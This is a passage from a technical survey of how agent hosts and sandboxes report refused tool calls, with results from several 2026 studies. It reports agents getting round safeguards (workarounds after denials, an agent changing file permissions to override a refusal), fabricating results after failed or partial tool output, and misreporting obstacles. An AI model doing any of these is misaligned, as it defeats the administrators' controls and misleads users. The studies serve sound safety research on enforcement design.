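The user can also approve a blocked action from a list. Claude Code then sends the model a message permitting it to retry the call, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. A developer can install a hook that sends such a message automatically. In both cases the model has to propose the call again, so the permission, like the refusal, is text that the model may or may not act on.

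A host can avoid some refusals by not offering a tool. When Claude Code runs with no user available to answer, it leaves out the tool for asking questions. This is similar to ENOSYS, the error for a missing system call, except that the model can detect that the tool is missing before trying to call it.

### Codex and two developer toolkits

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026 version) describes two controls on Codex. A sandbox limits which files a command can change and whether it can use the network, and an approval policy determines when Codex must ask to go beyond those limits. Under the `on-request` policy, Codex asks for approval, while under `never` it has to work within the limits without asking. An administrator can also have Codex ask about some kinds of request and reject others automatically.

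A person normally answers these requests, but since April 2026 a second agent can do it instead. If this reviewer denies a request, Codex returns the reviewer's rationale to the main agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it also adds an instruction with these parts:

- Don't pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution.
- Continue only with a materially safer alternative.
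- Otherwise, stop and ask the user.

The instruction covers the outcome as well as the command. If the reviewer refused to let the reporting agent upload the file to an outside site, the agent would also have to avoid sending it outside in any other way. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. They write that the rationale given with a rejection is meant to let Codex continue safely without asking the user. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

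Developers who build their own agents can choose the refusal message. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the run pauses and returns a list of pending calls. The developer's program approves or rejects each one and resumes the run from its saved state. According to OpenAI's guide to human review, a rejected call produces a standard message unless the program supplies its own. The program can also reject every later call to the same tool in that run.

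The SDK can stop the whole run instead. A developer can attach a check, called a guardrail, that raises an exception when a call breaks a rule. Unless the developer's program catches the exception, the run ends and the host doesn't call the model again, so the model receives no refusal.

Strands Agents, a toolkit from Amazon Web Services, can cancel a whole batch of tool calls that the model made together. Each call then gets an error result with a default or custom message. A harmless file read therefore fails if it is in the same batch as a forbidden upload, much as one error can cause a database to roll back an entire transaction. A developer can instead check each call separately and block only the upload.

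### Errors from outside servers

Many tools run on separate servers that hosts reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server can report a failure in two ways. It returns a *protocol error* in place of a result when it can't process the request, for example because the requested tool doesn't exist. A *tool error* is an ordinary result with the flag `isError` set to true and text describing the problem. If a server understands a request but its policy forbids the action, a tool error is the better fit.

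The `isError` flag doesn't distinguish a refusal from a fault. A document server can return `isError: true` because it forbids an upload or because its disk is full, so the text of the result has to make clear which happened.

MCP governs the messages between server and host, and each host determines what its model receives. Claude Code treats an MCP error result as a failed tool call, and Claude generally receives the error text as the result. If Claude Code blocks the call, the request never reaches the server, so there is no MCP error of either kind. Claude Code returns a separate type of error for calls with an unknown tool name or invalid arguments, before any hook runs.

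### When the sandbox refuses instead of the host

A host can check the command a model proposes, but that command may start other programs that make their own system calls. The operating-system sandbox restricts those programs too. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists Git, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit Codex's limits. On Linux, Codex builds its sandbox from seccomp and bubblewrap, a tool that limits the files and network connections a program can reach.

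Claude Code's permission rules and its sandbox don't cover the same tools. According to the University of Vermont's help page, Claude Code can reach a user's files through its built-in tools for reading and editing, or through shell commands and the programs they start. Permission rules govern the built-in tools, while the sandbox applies only to shell commands and their child processes, according to Anthropic's sandboxing guide.

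The reporting agent could therefore get two very different messages about the same forbidden upload. Suppose first that it proposes the upload directly and a hook checks the destination. The hook's author might have written this reason:

```
Upload refused: share.example.com is not an internal address.
Reports may be sent only to internal addresses.
```

Now suppose the company has an old publishing script that the host allows the agent to run, and the script tries to send the file to the same site with `curl`, a common program for transferring data. The host sees only the name of the script. The sandbox has no network access, so the upload fails, and the result might be:

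```
Exit code 6
curl: (6) Could not resolve host: share.example.com
```

The second message comes from a program that has no information about the sandbox, so the agent can't tell the refusal from a mistyped address or a network fault. A sender has the same problem when a firewall drops its packet.

Real failures can be just as misleading. Apache Magpie, an open-source project, documents one with `git push`, the command for sending code to a server. To log in, the command connects through a Unix socket (a channel between programs on the same machine) to a helper program that holds the user's keys. The sandbox refuses this connection with "Operation not permitted", but the user sees a message that the helper is unreachable or that permission was denied, which could equally mean that the server rejected the key.

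On Linux, recent versions of Claude Code also have a seccomp filter that blocks calls to create Unix sockets. The filter can check the socket's type because it is a plain number, but the path comes in a later call, so allowing the path in the sandbox settings doesn't help.

Claude Code partly makes up for unclear errors by prompting Claude to analyse why a command failed in the sandbox. Unless an administrator has disabled the option, Claude may then ask to run the command outside the sandbox, through the normal permission process. A sandbox failure can therefore lead to a request for more access, whereas a host's denial normally comes with an instruction to stop pursuing the forbidden outcome. This difference is a good reason for OpenAI's rule that Codex should not treat a reviewer's denial like "an ordinary sandbox error".

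In auto mode, a classifier can refuse network access before the sandbox has to block it. When a sandboxed command needs the network, Claude's tool call lists the hosts the command will contact. The classifier reviews this list together with the command, and an approved list opens those hosts for that command only. If Claude lists the file-sharing site, the classifier can refuse the upload with a reason before `curl` starts. If the script contacts a site that isn't on the list, the agent still gets only a failed command.

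OpenAI (2026) describes a similar mixture in its own staff's network policy, which allows expected destinations, blocks some others, such as pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### When the check itself fails

An enforcement point can also break or take too long. A program whose seccomp supervisor has crashed gets only the error ENOSYS, but agent hosts can give more detail. If the server that reviews actions for auto mode returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the call with a message that may include a cause, such as "timed out". According to Anthropic's error reference, the message also indicates whether retrying once can help. The user sees "Not run" instead of "Denied".

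Codex makes the same distinction. If its reviewer times out, the action doesn't run, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe, so the agent has less reason to abandon a harmless plan.

Hooks are less strict by default. If a hook crashes, runs too long or has a mistyped path, Claude Code usually carries on as if the hook had made no decision. Exit code 1, the usual sign of failure in Unix programs, doesn't normally block the call either, so a policy check written in the customary way may stop nothing. If an MCP tool used as a hook returns `isError: true`, Claude Code treats this as a failed check and continues. Since version 2.1.295, developers can make Claude Code block the call when a command hook or a web-based hook fails. Seccomp, by contrast, kills the program if a filter returns an action that the kernel doesn't recognise.

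Claude Code's sandbox also had a permissive default, at least in May 2026. If the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code warned the user and ran commands without it, unless a setting made the failure a fatal error.

### Text in place of an error code

The table compares the products' responses with those of seccomp and the Linux firewall. Claude Code's "kill" entry comes from HexDocs' *ClaudeCode.Hook.PermissionDecision.Deny*, which documents an unofficial toolkit for controlling Claude Code. In that toolkit, a denial can include a flag that interrupts the agent.

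| Response | Seccomp | Linux firewall | Claude Code | Codex | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | Ends the process or thread | None | A denial can interrupt the agent | Ends the turn after repeated denials | An exception ends the run |
| Error | Error number | Reject | Tool result with a rule name or reason | Rationale and instructions | Standard or custom message |
| Silent drop | A filter can fake success | Drop | Not intended, but a sandbox failure can hide the refusal | Not intended, but a sandbox failure can hide the refusal | The developer can write a message that hides the refusal |
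| Ask | User notification or trace | Another program can decide | Permission prompt or classifier | Approval prompt or reviewer agent | The run pauses for a decision |
| Log and allow | Log action | Log rule | A hook can record a call without deciding on it | Log export, off by default | Traces record tool calls |

In the "error" row, a program gets a number from a fixed list, while a model usually gets free text, which makes the model's response harder to predict. Programs in an agent host can still avoid relying on that text. For hooks that process a failed shell command, Anthropic's reference recommends using the exit code in the first line, because the format of the rest may change.

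Free text can also obscure the source of a refusal. An error number reaches a program through the kernel, even if a filter chose the number. Claude Code combines a command's normal output and error messages in one block. The words "Permission denied" in that block could come from the sandbox, a remote server, or a file that the command printed.

Text can express things that error numbers can't. Docker had to return ENOSYS to steer programs from `clone3` to `clone`, but a host can write that a policy forbids one call and allows another. The host can also tell the model to stop looking for alternatives, which EPERM only implies.

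A rule name such as `[Data Exfiltration]` comes from a known list, so an administrator can count how often each rule blocks something, and the user can look up the rule's full wording. But the name leaves out the details of the particular call, such as which address triggered the block.

Programs that monitor the agent can still get typed data. When an administrator turns on log export, Codex records whether each call was approved or denied and whether the configuration or the user decided. OpenAI's security team uses these logs to investigate alerts, see how often the network sandbox blocks a connection, and identify rules that need adjusting.

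## Does an agent do better when it is told that it was refused?

Agent hosts usually return a refusal as text, but a call can also fail inside a sandbox and leave the agent with a misleading error or an empty result. Several experiments from 2026 indicate how much it matters what the agent is told. In a *silent denial*, the agent isn't told that a policy blocked its call. In a *bare denial*, it is told only that the host refused the call. In an *explained denial*, it is also told the reason or the missing condition.

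### Three kinds of refusal in 70 attacks

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of drop against reject for agents. The system, also called MetaPermit, is an enforcement point that protects against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to refund Bob, but a note in the transaction list contains an instruction to send the money to Eve. Before each tool call runs, a language model answers five set questions about it, such as whether the arguments fit the user's request. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision. The rules block the transfer to Eve, but the agent can still pay Bob.

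The researchers picked 70 attack cases in which the system refuses calls and ran the model MiniMax-M2.7 on them under each kind of denial. The bare message was "Tool call denied". The case counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Silent | Bare | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the user's task | 35 of 70 (50.0%) | 37 of 70 (52.9%) | 42 of 70 (60.0%) |
| Attack succeeded | 2 of 70 (2.9%) | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
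| Cases with at least one refusal | 43 | 40 | Probably 48 |
| Share of those with a repeated refusal | 76.7% | 70.0% | 56.3% |
| Share of those in which the agent still completed the task | 34.9% | 32.5% | 50.0% |

Agents' behavior varies from run to run, so in each setting the host refused nothing in some 20 to 30 cases, and the message couldn't have made a difference there. In the cases with a refusal, agents completed 13 of 40 tasks with the bare message and 15 of 43 with no message, so the bare message didn't help. Its small lead in the top row comes entirely from the cases without a refusal.

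Agents completed more tasks when denials came with an explanation, about 24 of 48. A likely reason is that MetaPermit also blocks harmless calls by mistake. In the main tests with this model, agents completed 62.8% of tasks without MetaPermit and 53.9% with it. After a mistaken block, the agent has to find a call that the policy allows, which is easier if it knows what was wrong with the first one.

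The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. If the messages had no effect, a gap of seven completed tasks between two groups of 70 would turn up about one time in four. Repeated refusals were less common with explained denials than with silent ones, and the evidence for this difference is somewhat stronger, since chance would produce it roughly one time in twenty.

The two successful attacks under silence are weak evidence. If attacks succeeded at random across the three groups, both would fall in the same group about a third of the time. The two attacks also may not have actually succeeded. When Ma and colleagues examined six apparent successes against MetaPermit in their main tests, they found the attacker's text only in the model's reasoning, where the model was rejecting it. That audit didn't cover the smaller test.

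The paper also doesn't specify what the agent received in the silent setting. An empty result, a false report of success and a missing result would all count as silent, and they could affect an agent quite differently.

### Missing data and locked files

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) has much more data on how agents respond to different kinds of failed call. Its testbed, RetryRealistic, gives an agent eight tools for working with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of its 30 tasks has a second route to the answer in case the first is blocked.

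In each run, the testbed makes a chosen call fail in one of nine ways. Seven are faults, such as a timeout or a locked database. The other two are refusals, where either the operating system won't let the agent read a file or a request requires a login the agent doesn't have. Timeouts, network errors and database locks clear up on half of the retries, and the other failures are permanent.

Four models made 2,100 such runs: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known result. A run counted as a *fabrication* if the agent confidently stated a result it had never obtained, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no answer. The table shows six of the nine kinds of failure.

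| What went wrong | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returned partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Tool returned malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Operating system denied permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Call timed out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Request required a login | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| File or other item not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |

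Partial data was the most dangerous failure because nothing about it looked wrong. In one example, a tool returned half the rows of a revenue table, and the agent reported total revenue "across all rows" as 32,000 instead of 48,750. The 38.3% is probably an underestimate because in 84 of the 307 runs with this failure, the result contained nothing the testbed could remove or alter.

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts bad data the first time it sees it, then builds an answer on it. The runs don't fit the other explanation they had considered, that agents retry repeatedly and then invent something under pressure. When the data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. When a permanent failure was visible, agents that retried the same call three or more times fabricated in only 7% of runs. An agent can't mistake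 a permission error for a sales figure, so most agents that got such an error reported that they couldn't obtain the data.

An access policy can also produce partial data. For example, PostgreSQL's row policies can silently leave out rows. If the reporting agent lacked access to one region's sales, it could add up the rest and present the sum as the company's total.

A clear refusal made agents more honest, but it didn't make them respect the restriction. The testbed normally prevented agents from changing a file's permissions. When the researchers allowed this on 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4's success rate after a permission error rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. They counted this as recovery, but in a company it could mean that an agent had overridden its administrator.

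### The same failure with different contents

The nine failures differ in more than their messages. For example, a locked file stays locked whichever tool the agent tries, while a timeout may disappear on the next attempt. The researchers therefore ran a separate test in which the same call failed at the same point and only the returned content changed. They ran each version 324 times, across 27 tasks and all four models.

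| Content the agent received | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message denying access to the data | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Replacing partial data with a denial cut fabrication by more than half. The effect varied a lot between models. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate fell from 25% to zero, while the smaller Llama model's fell only from 37% to 33%.

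The gap between an empty result and a denial is much smaller, about 12 runs in 324, and could be due to chance. If a silent denial means an empty result, it did only slightly worse than an explicit denial in this test. However, the tasks asked for data that the agent had good reason to expect, so an empty result was suspicious in itself.

An empty result is riskier when "nothing" is a believable answer. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial data services that return a success code and no records when they don't recognise a search term. One people-search service found 28,417 people with the seniority `vp` at companies of a certain size, but none with `vice_president`. The service's published description didn't rule out the longer term.

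The researchers gave 12 models ordinary questions that led to such searches, and 94 runs ended with no records. The agent tried another term in 11 of those runs but never found the missing records. In 41% of the 94 runs, it told the user that no such people or companies existed, though often with a caveat, and in 12% it supplied a figure of its own. Agents made no such denials in a comparison where the search returned real records. All four authors have ties to Monid, whose service they used to reach the data, but the errors came from the services behind it.

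Silence can also lead an agent to report a refusal that never happened. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models tools that returned empty or damaged results with a success code, although no policy forbade anything. In 56.6% of responses, the agent treated the result as real, for example by reporting that a record didn't exist. The agent blamed a restriction in only one of 396 responses, but in 15 of 380 after Singh added a general instruction to protect privacy and security. One agent told a user that privacy protocols prevented it from looking up a patient's allergies, when the tool had failed.

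### Can an agent learn to notice?

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents in six models notice when a tool fails. Agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which nothing was wrong, so they probably caught some of the wrong values by luck. Telling two of the models to check every result did not improve their detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

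Kaynar and colleagues got a similar result when they told agents to report missing data and never make up a value. Fabrication after permission errors fell from 15% to 6%, but when agents received partial data, it went from 38% to 40%. The instruction helped only when the agent had already seen that something was wrong.

A more specific instruction can work if the failure is visible to the agent. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions that only a tool could answer, such as the balance of a fictional account. The tool never returned a usable value. When the tool reported an error, none of the model's answers was dishonest. When it reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", which is close to a silent denial, the researchers classed 45.3% of answers as dishonest. That figure overstates how often the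 model invented something, because it includes answers that repeated the placeholder as if it were the value.

They then required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. The instruction listed signs of failure, including empty results and redacted placeholders. Across all eight kinds of failure tested, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. This wouldn't have helped the agent that received half a revenue table, because the rows looked normal. If a host can detect that it has withheld something, it can solve the problem more directly by labelling the result as a refusal.

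Noticing a problem doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the task. In Kraishan's study, 55.6% of the runs in which the agent noticed the failure ended in the expected state, compared with 55.7% of the other runs. The comparison is rough, since wrong values were both the hardest failure to notice and one of the least disruptive. Among runs with the same kind of failure, those in which the agent noticed it did somewhat better, but part of that difference came from which models were better at noticing. The main benefit of telling an agent about a refusal may be that it reports more accurately to the user.

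### Why silence is worse for a model than for a network client

When a firewall drops a client's packets, the client's own operating system eventually reports a timeout. Until then the client has no connection and no data, so it can't mistake the silence for a successful exchange.

A model may get no timeout. If the host sends no result and has no time limit of its own, the run hangs. If the host sends an empty result instead, the model continues immediately and gets no later error showing that the result was false.

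The agent also usually needs what the call was meant to return. Charliecloud's false successes work because most builds never depend on the change they requested, but an agent that asks for sales figures will put them in the report. The manager reads that report without seeing the tool results, so the agent can turn an empty or partial result into a confident statement that doesn't mention the refusal.

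### Models that answer anyway

An explicit refusal helps only if the model takes it into account. Chandradevan and colleagues tested this with a search tool that returned a notice instead of irrelevant passages when it had no answer. They ran each of 557 questions twice, once with a full index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and once with the relevant articles removed.

They compared the notice with a sentence in the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The sentence required the model to answer "unknown" if the search results didn't support an answer. The table shows how often models declined to answer when the relevant articles were missing.

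| Models | Neither | System prompt only | Notice from the tool only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% | 32.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 17.3% | 3.2% |

For the first three models, the notice also cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. The form of the notice mattered less than removing the irrelevant passages. The notice in the table consisted of the code `NULL_RESULT` and a sentence of explanation. When the tool returned only the code, these models declined 79.5% of the time, and when it returned an empty list, they declined 79.4% of the time. But when the tool kept the passages and put a warning in front of them, the models declined only 29.2% of the time. This fits the RetryRealistic results, in which plausible but useless data did more harm than an empty result.

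The researchers' explanation for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, that they answered from memory, fits their accuracy. They were right about as often without the notice (on 37% of the unanswerable questions) as with it, so they did know many of the answers. But they also gave answers marked wrong on about 43% of the questions after a notice, so memory was far from a safe substitute. (The automatic marking counted some correct answers as wrong.)

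Memory doesn't explain why the same models responded more to the system prompt. The reason may be that developers train models to give tool results less authority than a developer's instructions, which helps against prompt injection. The notice in the table also only reported that the search had failed, whereas the system prompt gave the model instructions. When the researchers added advice to the notice to try another query or answer "unknown", the two models still declined only about 6% of the time. That suggests the source of the instruction matters, although the system prompt was also more strongly worded.

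Search-R1, the smaller model, almost never declined to answer. The researchers attribute this to its training, which rewarded answers that matched the correct one and never rewarded "unknown". The model searched more after the notice, averaging 4.6 searches instead of 2.9 on one set of questions, but then answered anyway. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by including a version of the model trained with a different reward.

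We can infer little from these results about whether Sonnet or Opus would respect a policy denial. A model may know a fact that its search tool can't find, but it can't recall a company's unpublished sales figures or upload a file from memory.

### When silence makes sense

The best argument for refusing silently is that a refusal can reveal secrets. Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that a manipulated agent could pass on what it learns from a refusal. If a document's existence is confidential, an explained denial may reveal it.

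The MetaPermit test provides no evidence that hiding a restriction from an agent keeps it from trying to get around it. After a first refusal, agents under silent denial attempted an average of 5.3 further tool calls, against 4.3 with the bare message and 4.9 with an explanation. They also ran into repeated refusals most often. An agent that has no notice of a policy may keep trying because it still needs the result.

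A host can sometimes keep a forbidden document secret and still give the agent a clear error. It can return the same "not found" error that it returns for a document that doesn't exist, much as a firewall can send a reset that looks like the answer from a closed port. In RetryRealistic, "not found" errors led to fabrication in 11.1% of runs, less than a third of the rate for partial data. The error is still misleading, so the agent may waste time looking for the document elsewhere and will probably tell the user that it doesn't exist. If the user is allowed to know about the restriction, the host has to tell them separately.

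## What should a refusal say to an agent?

After a failed call, an agent has to decide whether to try another way, just as a program does when `clone3` fails with EPERM or ENOSYS. If a fault caused the failure, the agent can sensibly retry or use another tool. If a policy forbids the result, the agent shouldn't look for another way to reach it, because that is what the policy's author wanted to prevent. It should instead meet the policy's conditions, ask someone, or leave out that part of the task.

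Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, found that agents persist less after a stated refusal than after a fault, and that recovery advice meant for faults weakens this effect. So agents can use the distinction if the message makes it clear. But labeling each failure as only a refusal or a fault may be too coarse. The policy never allows some forbidden calls but would allow others after the customer confirms, and the agent's next step depends on which kind it has made.

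### Agents that got only system errors

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested what coding agents do when nobody tells them about a policy. It ran 12 agents on 89 command-line tasks in a testbed called Boundary-Bench. The strictest policy limited network access to a fixed list of about 200 domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator privileges. The agents encountered these limits only as ordinary errors. A request to a blocked website returned 403 ("Forbidden"), writing to a protected folder produced a "read-only file system" error, and privileged operations failed with EPERM ("operation not permitted").

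The policy made seven tasks impossible. The researchers confirmed that each of the other 82 still had a permitted solution, and compared how the agents' runs on those tasks ended.

| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Timeout | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Early stop | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up quickly. An "early stop" is a failed run among the shortest tenth for its task. An agent that worked for a while and then reported an obstacle would count under "wrong solution", so the table doesn't show how often agents reported the restrictions.

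The agents mostly built workarounds. Davidovich and colleagues examined GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks where the policy roughly tripled the median cost of a run. They attributed 97% of the increase to workarounds, such as compiling tools from source code or finding substitute data. On one task, the extra work kept the success rate at about 84%. On the other, the success rate fell from 90% to 29%.

These workarounds weren't necessarily violations. One task needed a statistics package, and in 31 of 36 runs its usual download sites returned 403. The agents tried mirrors until they found the package in a repository that the policy allowed. In another task, the required file was available only from a blocked site, so searching couldn't help. In 13 runs the agent submitted the correct answer to that task anyway, possibly because the model had memorised it. The agents got the same 403 in both tasks,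 so they couldn't tell from it whether to keep looking.

Runs that hit the network block averaged 10.5 network denials. Runs that hit a privilege restriction averaged 1.4 privilege denials, and runs that hit a read-only folder had exactly one denial. The researchers estimate that 62% of the blocked network requests went to a destination the policy had already blocked in the same run. They found no repeated attempts after EPERM ("operation not permitted") or the read-only error.

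Agents may treat EPERM as final and 403 as a reason to try again, but there are other possible explanations. Package installers retry downloads automatically, and an agent may succeed with a different website, whereas it has no second set of privileges to try. The counting also differed, because the network proxy logged every request it blocked, while the researchers had to infer file refusals from error text and merged repeated output. No agent in this study received an explained refusal, so we can't tell how much of the wasted effort a better message would have saved.

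### A rule and a hint against a bare denial

LEANGUARD's developers, Sankar and colleagues, did vary the message. They gave five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, 278 customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Each model attempted every task once without enforcement, once with bare denials and once with explained denials. The bare denial stated only that the call hadn't run. The explained denial named the rule the call broke and gave a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

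| | No enforcement | Bare denial | Explained denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | – | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later completed properly | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Denials followed by the same call and another denial | – | 30% | 22% |

Agents properly completed 9.1% of denied actions when the refusal included an explanation, up from 5.5% without one. An action counts as properly completed if the agent met the missing requirement, for example by getting the customer's confirmation, and the host then allowed the action. If the explanation made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about one time in 50 (p = 0.02). Even with an explanation, agents failed to properly complete about nine in ten denied actions.

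The effect on whole tasks is less certain. Bare denials significantly lowered task success compared with no enforcement (p = 0.007), while explained denials didn't (p = 0.21). But the difference between the two messages wasn't significant (p = 0.13), so these results don't establish that explanations restored the lost success. Agents with explained denials completed 28 more tasks out of 1,390 than agents with bare denials, and only ten of these came from runs in which an agent properly completed a denied action.

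Nearly half of the drop in blocked calls came from the 2-billion-parameter model, whose blocked calls fell from 271 to 144. The smallest model gained little. It repeated the refused call unchanged after 22% of denials with either message, and it properly completed five denied actions in each setting.

The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse with explanations, completing 71.2% of tasks instead of 75.9%. The difference is probably due to chance (p = 0.16). The two settings gave different results on 73 tasks, but on 51 of those neither run contained a denial, so the message couldn't have mattered. Of the remaining 22, the model completed 13 only with the bare denial and nine only with the explained one. The same model also had the largest increase in properly completed actions with explanations, from three to ten. Some of the gains in the four models that did better with explanations may also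 come from runs without a denial.

The evidence that explanations help is moderate. It agrees with the MetaPermit test by Ma and colleagues, but it comes from one family of models and from simulated customers. The explained denial contained both a rule and a hint, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

Sankar and colleagues also sorted all 1,613 policy denials by what would have fixed them, which indicates what agents would need to learn from a refusal.

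| What the agent needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| One of its own tools, in place of one that wasn't available to it | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as authenticating the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Nothing, because the policy didn't allow the action | 153 |

A plain "not permitted" would have been a complete answer for only the last 153. In almost four cases out of five, the agent or the customer could have done something to make a permitted way forward available. An agent that treated every denial as final would have abandoned a lot of legitimate work, but trying to get past every denial would have wasted calls on the other 344.

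For some denials, a host could also supply the corrected call. After the experiment, the researchers ran a program that searched for small changes to the 252 calls with unsuitable arguments. It found permitted versions of 88 of them, in a median time of two milliseconds. Most of those 88 were refunds that the agent had tried to send to the wrong payment method. The agents never received these corrections, so their effect on task success is unknown.

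### When advice makes things worse

A hint helps only if the agent can follow it. Many MCP servers wrap web services whose error messages were written for human developers. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) covers 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used servers. Of these messages, 949 included a next step for the caller. Half of these steps depended on something the server couldn't check, such as whether the caller had a terminal. Of the 67 steps for credential errors, 62 required a terminal command, a configuration change or a visit to a web page.

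The researchers then tested how such text affects agents that can act only through a server's tools. They wrote six versions of the error message for each of 168 situations in which a tool call fails, and gave each version three times to each of five OpenAI models, for 15,120 trials. The table shows how often the agent recovered from three of the seven kinds of failure.

| Message after the failed call | Expired login | Missing permission | Rate limit |
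|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 0% | 59% |
| The cause | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| The cause and a correct but general step | 84% | 28% | 6% |
| The cause and the name of the right tool to call | 84% | 53% | 88% |
| The cause and the name of a wrong tool | 81% | 0% | 66% |
| The cause and a step the agent couldn't carry out | 45% | 0% | 8% |

After an expired login, the agent could recover by calling the login tool with credentials it had used earlier. Most agents did this if they knew the cause. When the error message also included a terminal command that they couldn't run, the recovery rate fell from 82% to 45%. GPT-5.5's rate fell by only 18 percentage points, but the rate for GPT-6 Astra, the largest and newest model in the test, fell from 75% to 6%. In most of its failed trials, Astra left the user to fix the login, even though the login tool was available.

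Xu and Wu think newer models give more weight to written instructions, which fits the vendors' descriptions. If so, a careless hint in a refusal could become more harmful as models improve. However, the test covered only one vendor's models, and GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the GPT-6 models, lost 26 points.

The rate-limit results show that an accurate cause can be unhelpful by itself. After "Operation failed", agents often repeated the call, and it worked. When they learned they had hit a rate limit, nearly all of them stopped, even if the message added "Wait before retrying". When the message named the call to repeat, they recovered in 88% of trials. The test exaggerates the harm of stopping, because the repeated call always succeeded immediately, while a real rate limit might well have blocked it. But an agent without a clock can't act on "wait", so the host would have to do the waiting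 or provide a tool for it.

The missing-permission case is closest to a policy refusal. The service rejected one tool until the agent logged in again. Knowing the cause didn't help, because nothing in it pointed to a new login. The message "Please re-authorize to continue" raised recovery to 28%, and naming the login tool raised it to 53%. This suggests that a refusal should name any remedy as a tool call, and should leave out the next step when the agent has no legitimate one.

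Extra text in the error message made little difference when the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing field or a number in the wrong format. Recovery stayed within four points of what it was with "Operation failed" alone, presumably because the agent could see the mistake in its call.

A host can filter messages from outside servers, though it can't rewrite them all by hand. Xu and Wu used a small model to delete the suggested steps from the expired-login messages, and the recovery rate for messages that had suggested an unusable terminal command returned to 82%. The same filter would do harm when a permission is missing, because it would delete the only pointer to the remedy.

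### Small models that repeat a failed call

With very small models, the wording of the error may hardly matter. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It measured how likely each model was to write a particular wrong call before and after the conversation included that call and its error message. Among four candidate calls, the wrong call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%.

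The main cause was the presence of the call's text, which these models tend to copy. It accounted for 83% of the effect. In a follow-up with two of the models, Gumaan changed how the failure appeared in the conversation:

- Shortening the error to a category name, or adding a corrective hint, made no clear difference.
- An instruction not to repeat failed calls made no clear difference either.
- Quoting the failed call in the error message made an exact repeat nearly four times as likely in the 135-million-parameter model, but had no clear effect in the larger one.
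- A second failure of the same call made another repeat about 28 times as likely as it was after one failure.

Gumaan also let a model with half a billion parameters work freely on 24 tasks. When failed calls stayed in the conversation, as they usually do, 31% of the model's failed actions were exact copies of earlier failures. Deleting the failed call raised this to 80%, because the model always chose its most likely next words and the deletion returned it to the situation that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure lowered the rate to 16%, although with so few tasks that could be chance. Preventing the model from writing the same text again lowered it to 8%. Neither of those last two changes improved task success, but the instruction not to repeat calls raised it from 42% to 58%, for reasons the study couldn't identify.

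The agents in this study failed because of mistakes rather than a policy, and the models are far smaller than those in commercial coding agents. Within each model family, larger models were less prone to copying. LEANGUARD's results fit this pattern, since its smallest model was the only one that repeated refused calls just as often with an explanation as without one. A host that runs a small model should therefore describe the refused call instead of quoting it, and detect repeats itself.

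### A refusal for the monthly report

Suppose the reporting agent has just tried to upload the monthly report to an outside file-sharing site. The host could return this message:

```
status: refused by policy, not a technical fault
forbidden: sending the monthly report outside the company by any route
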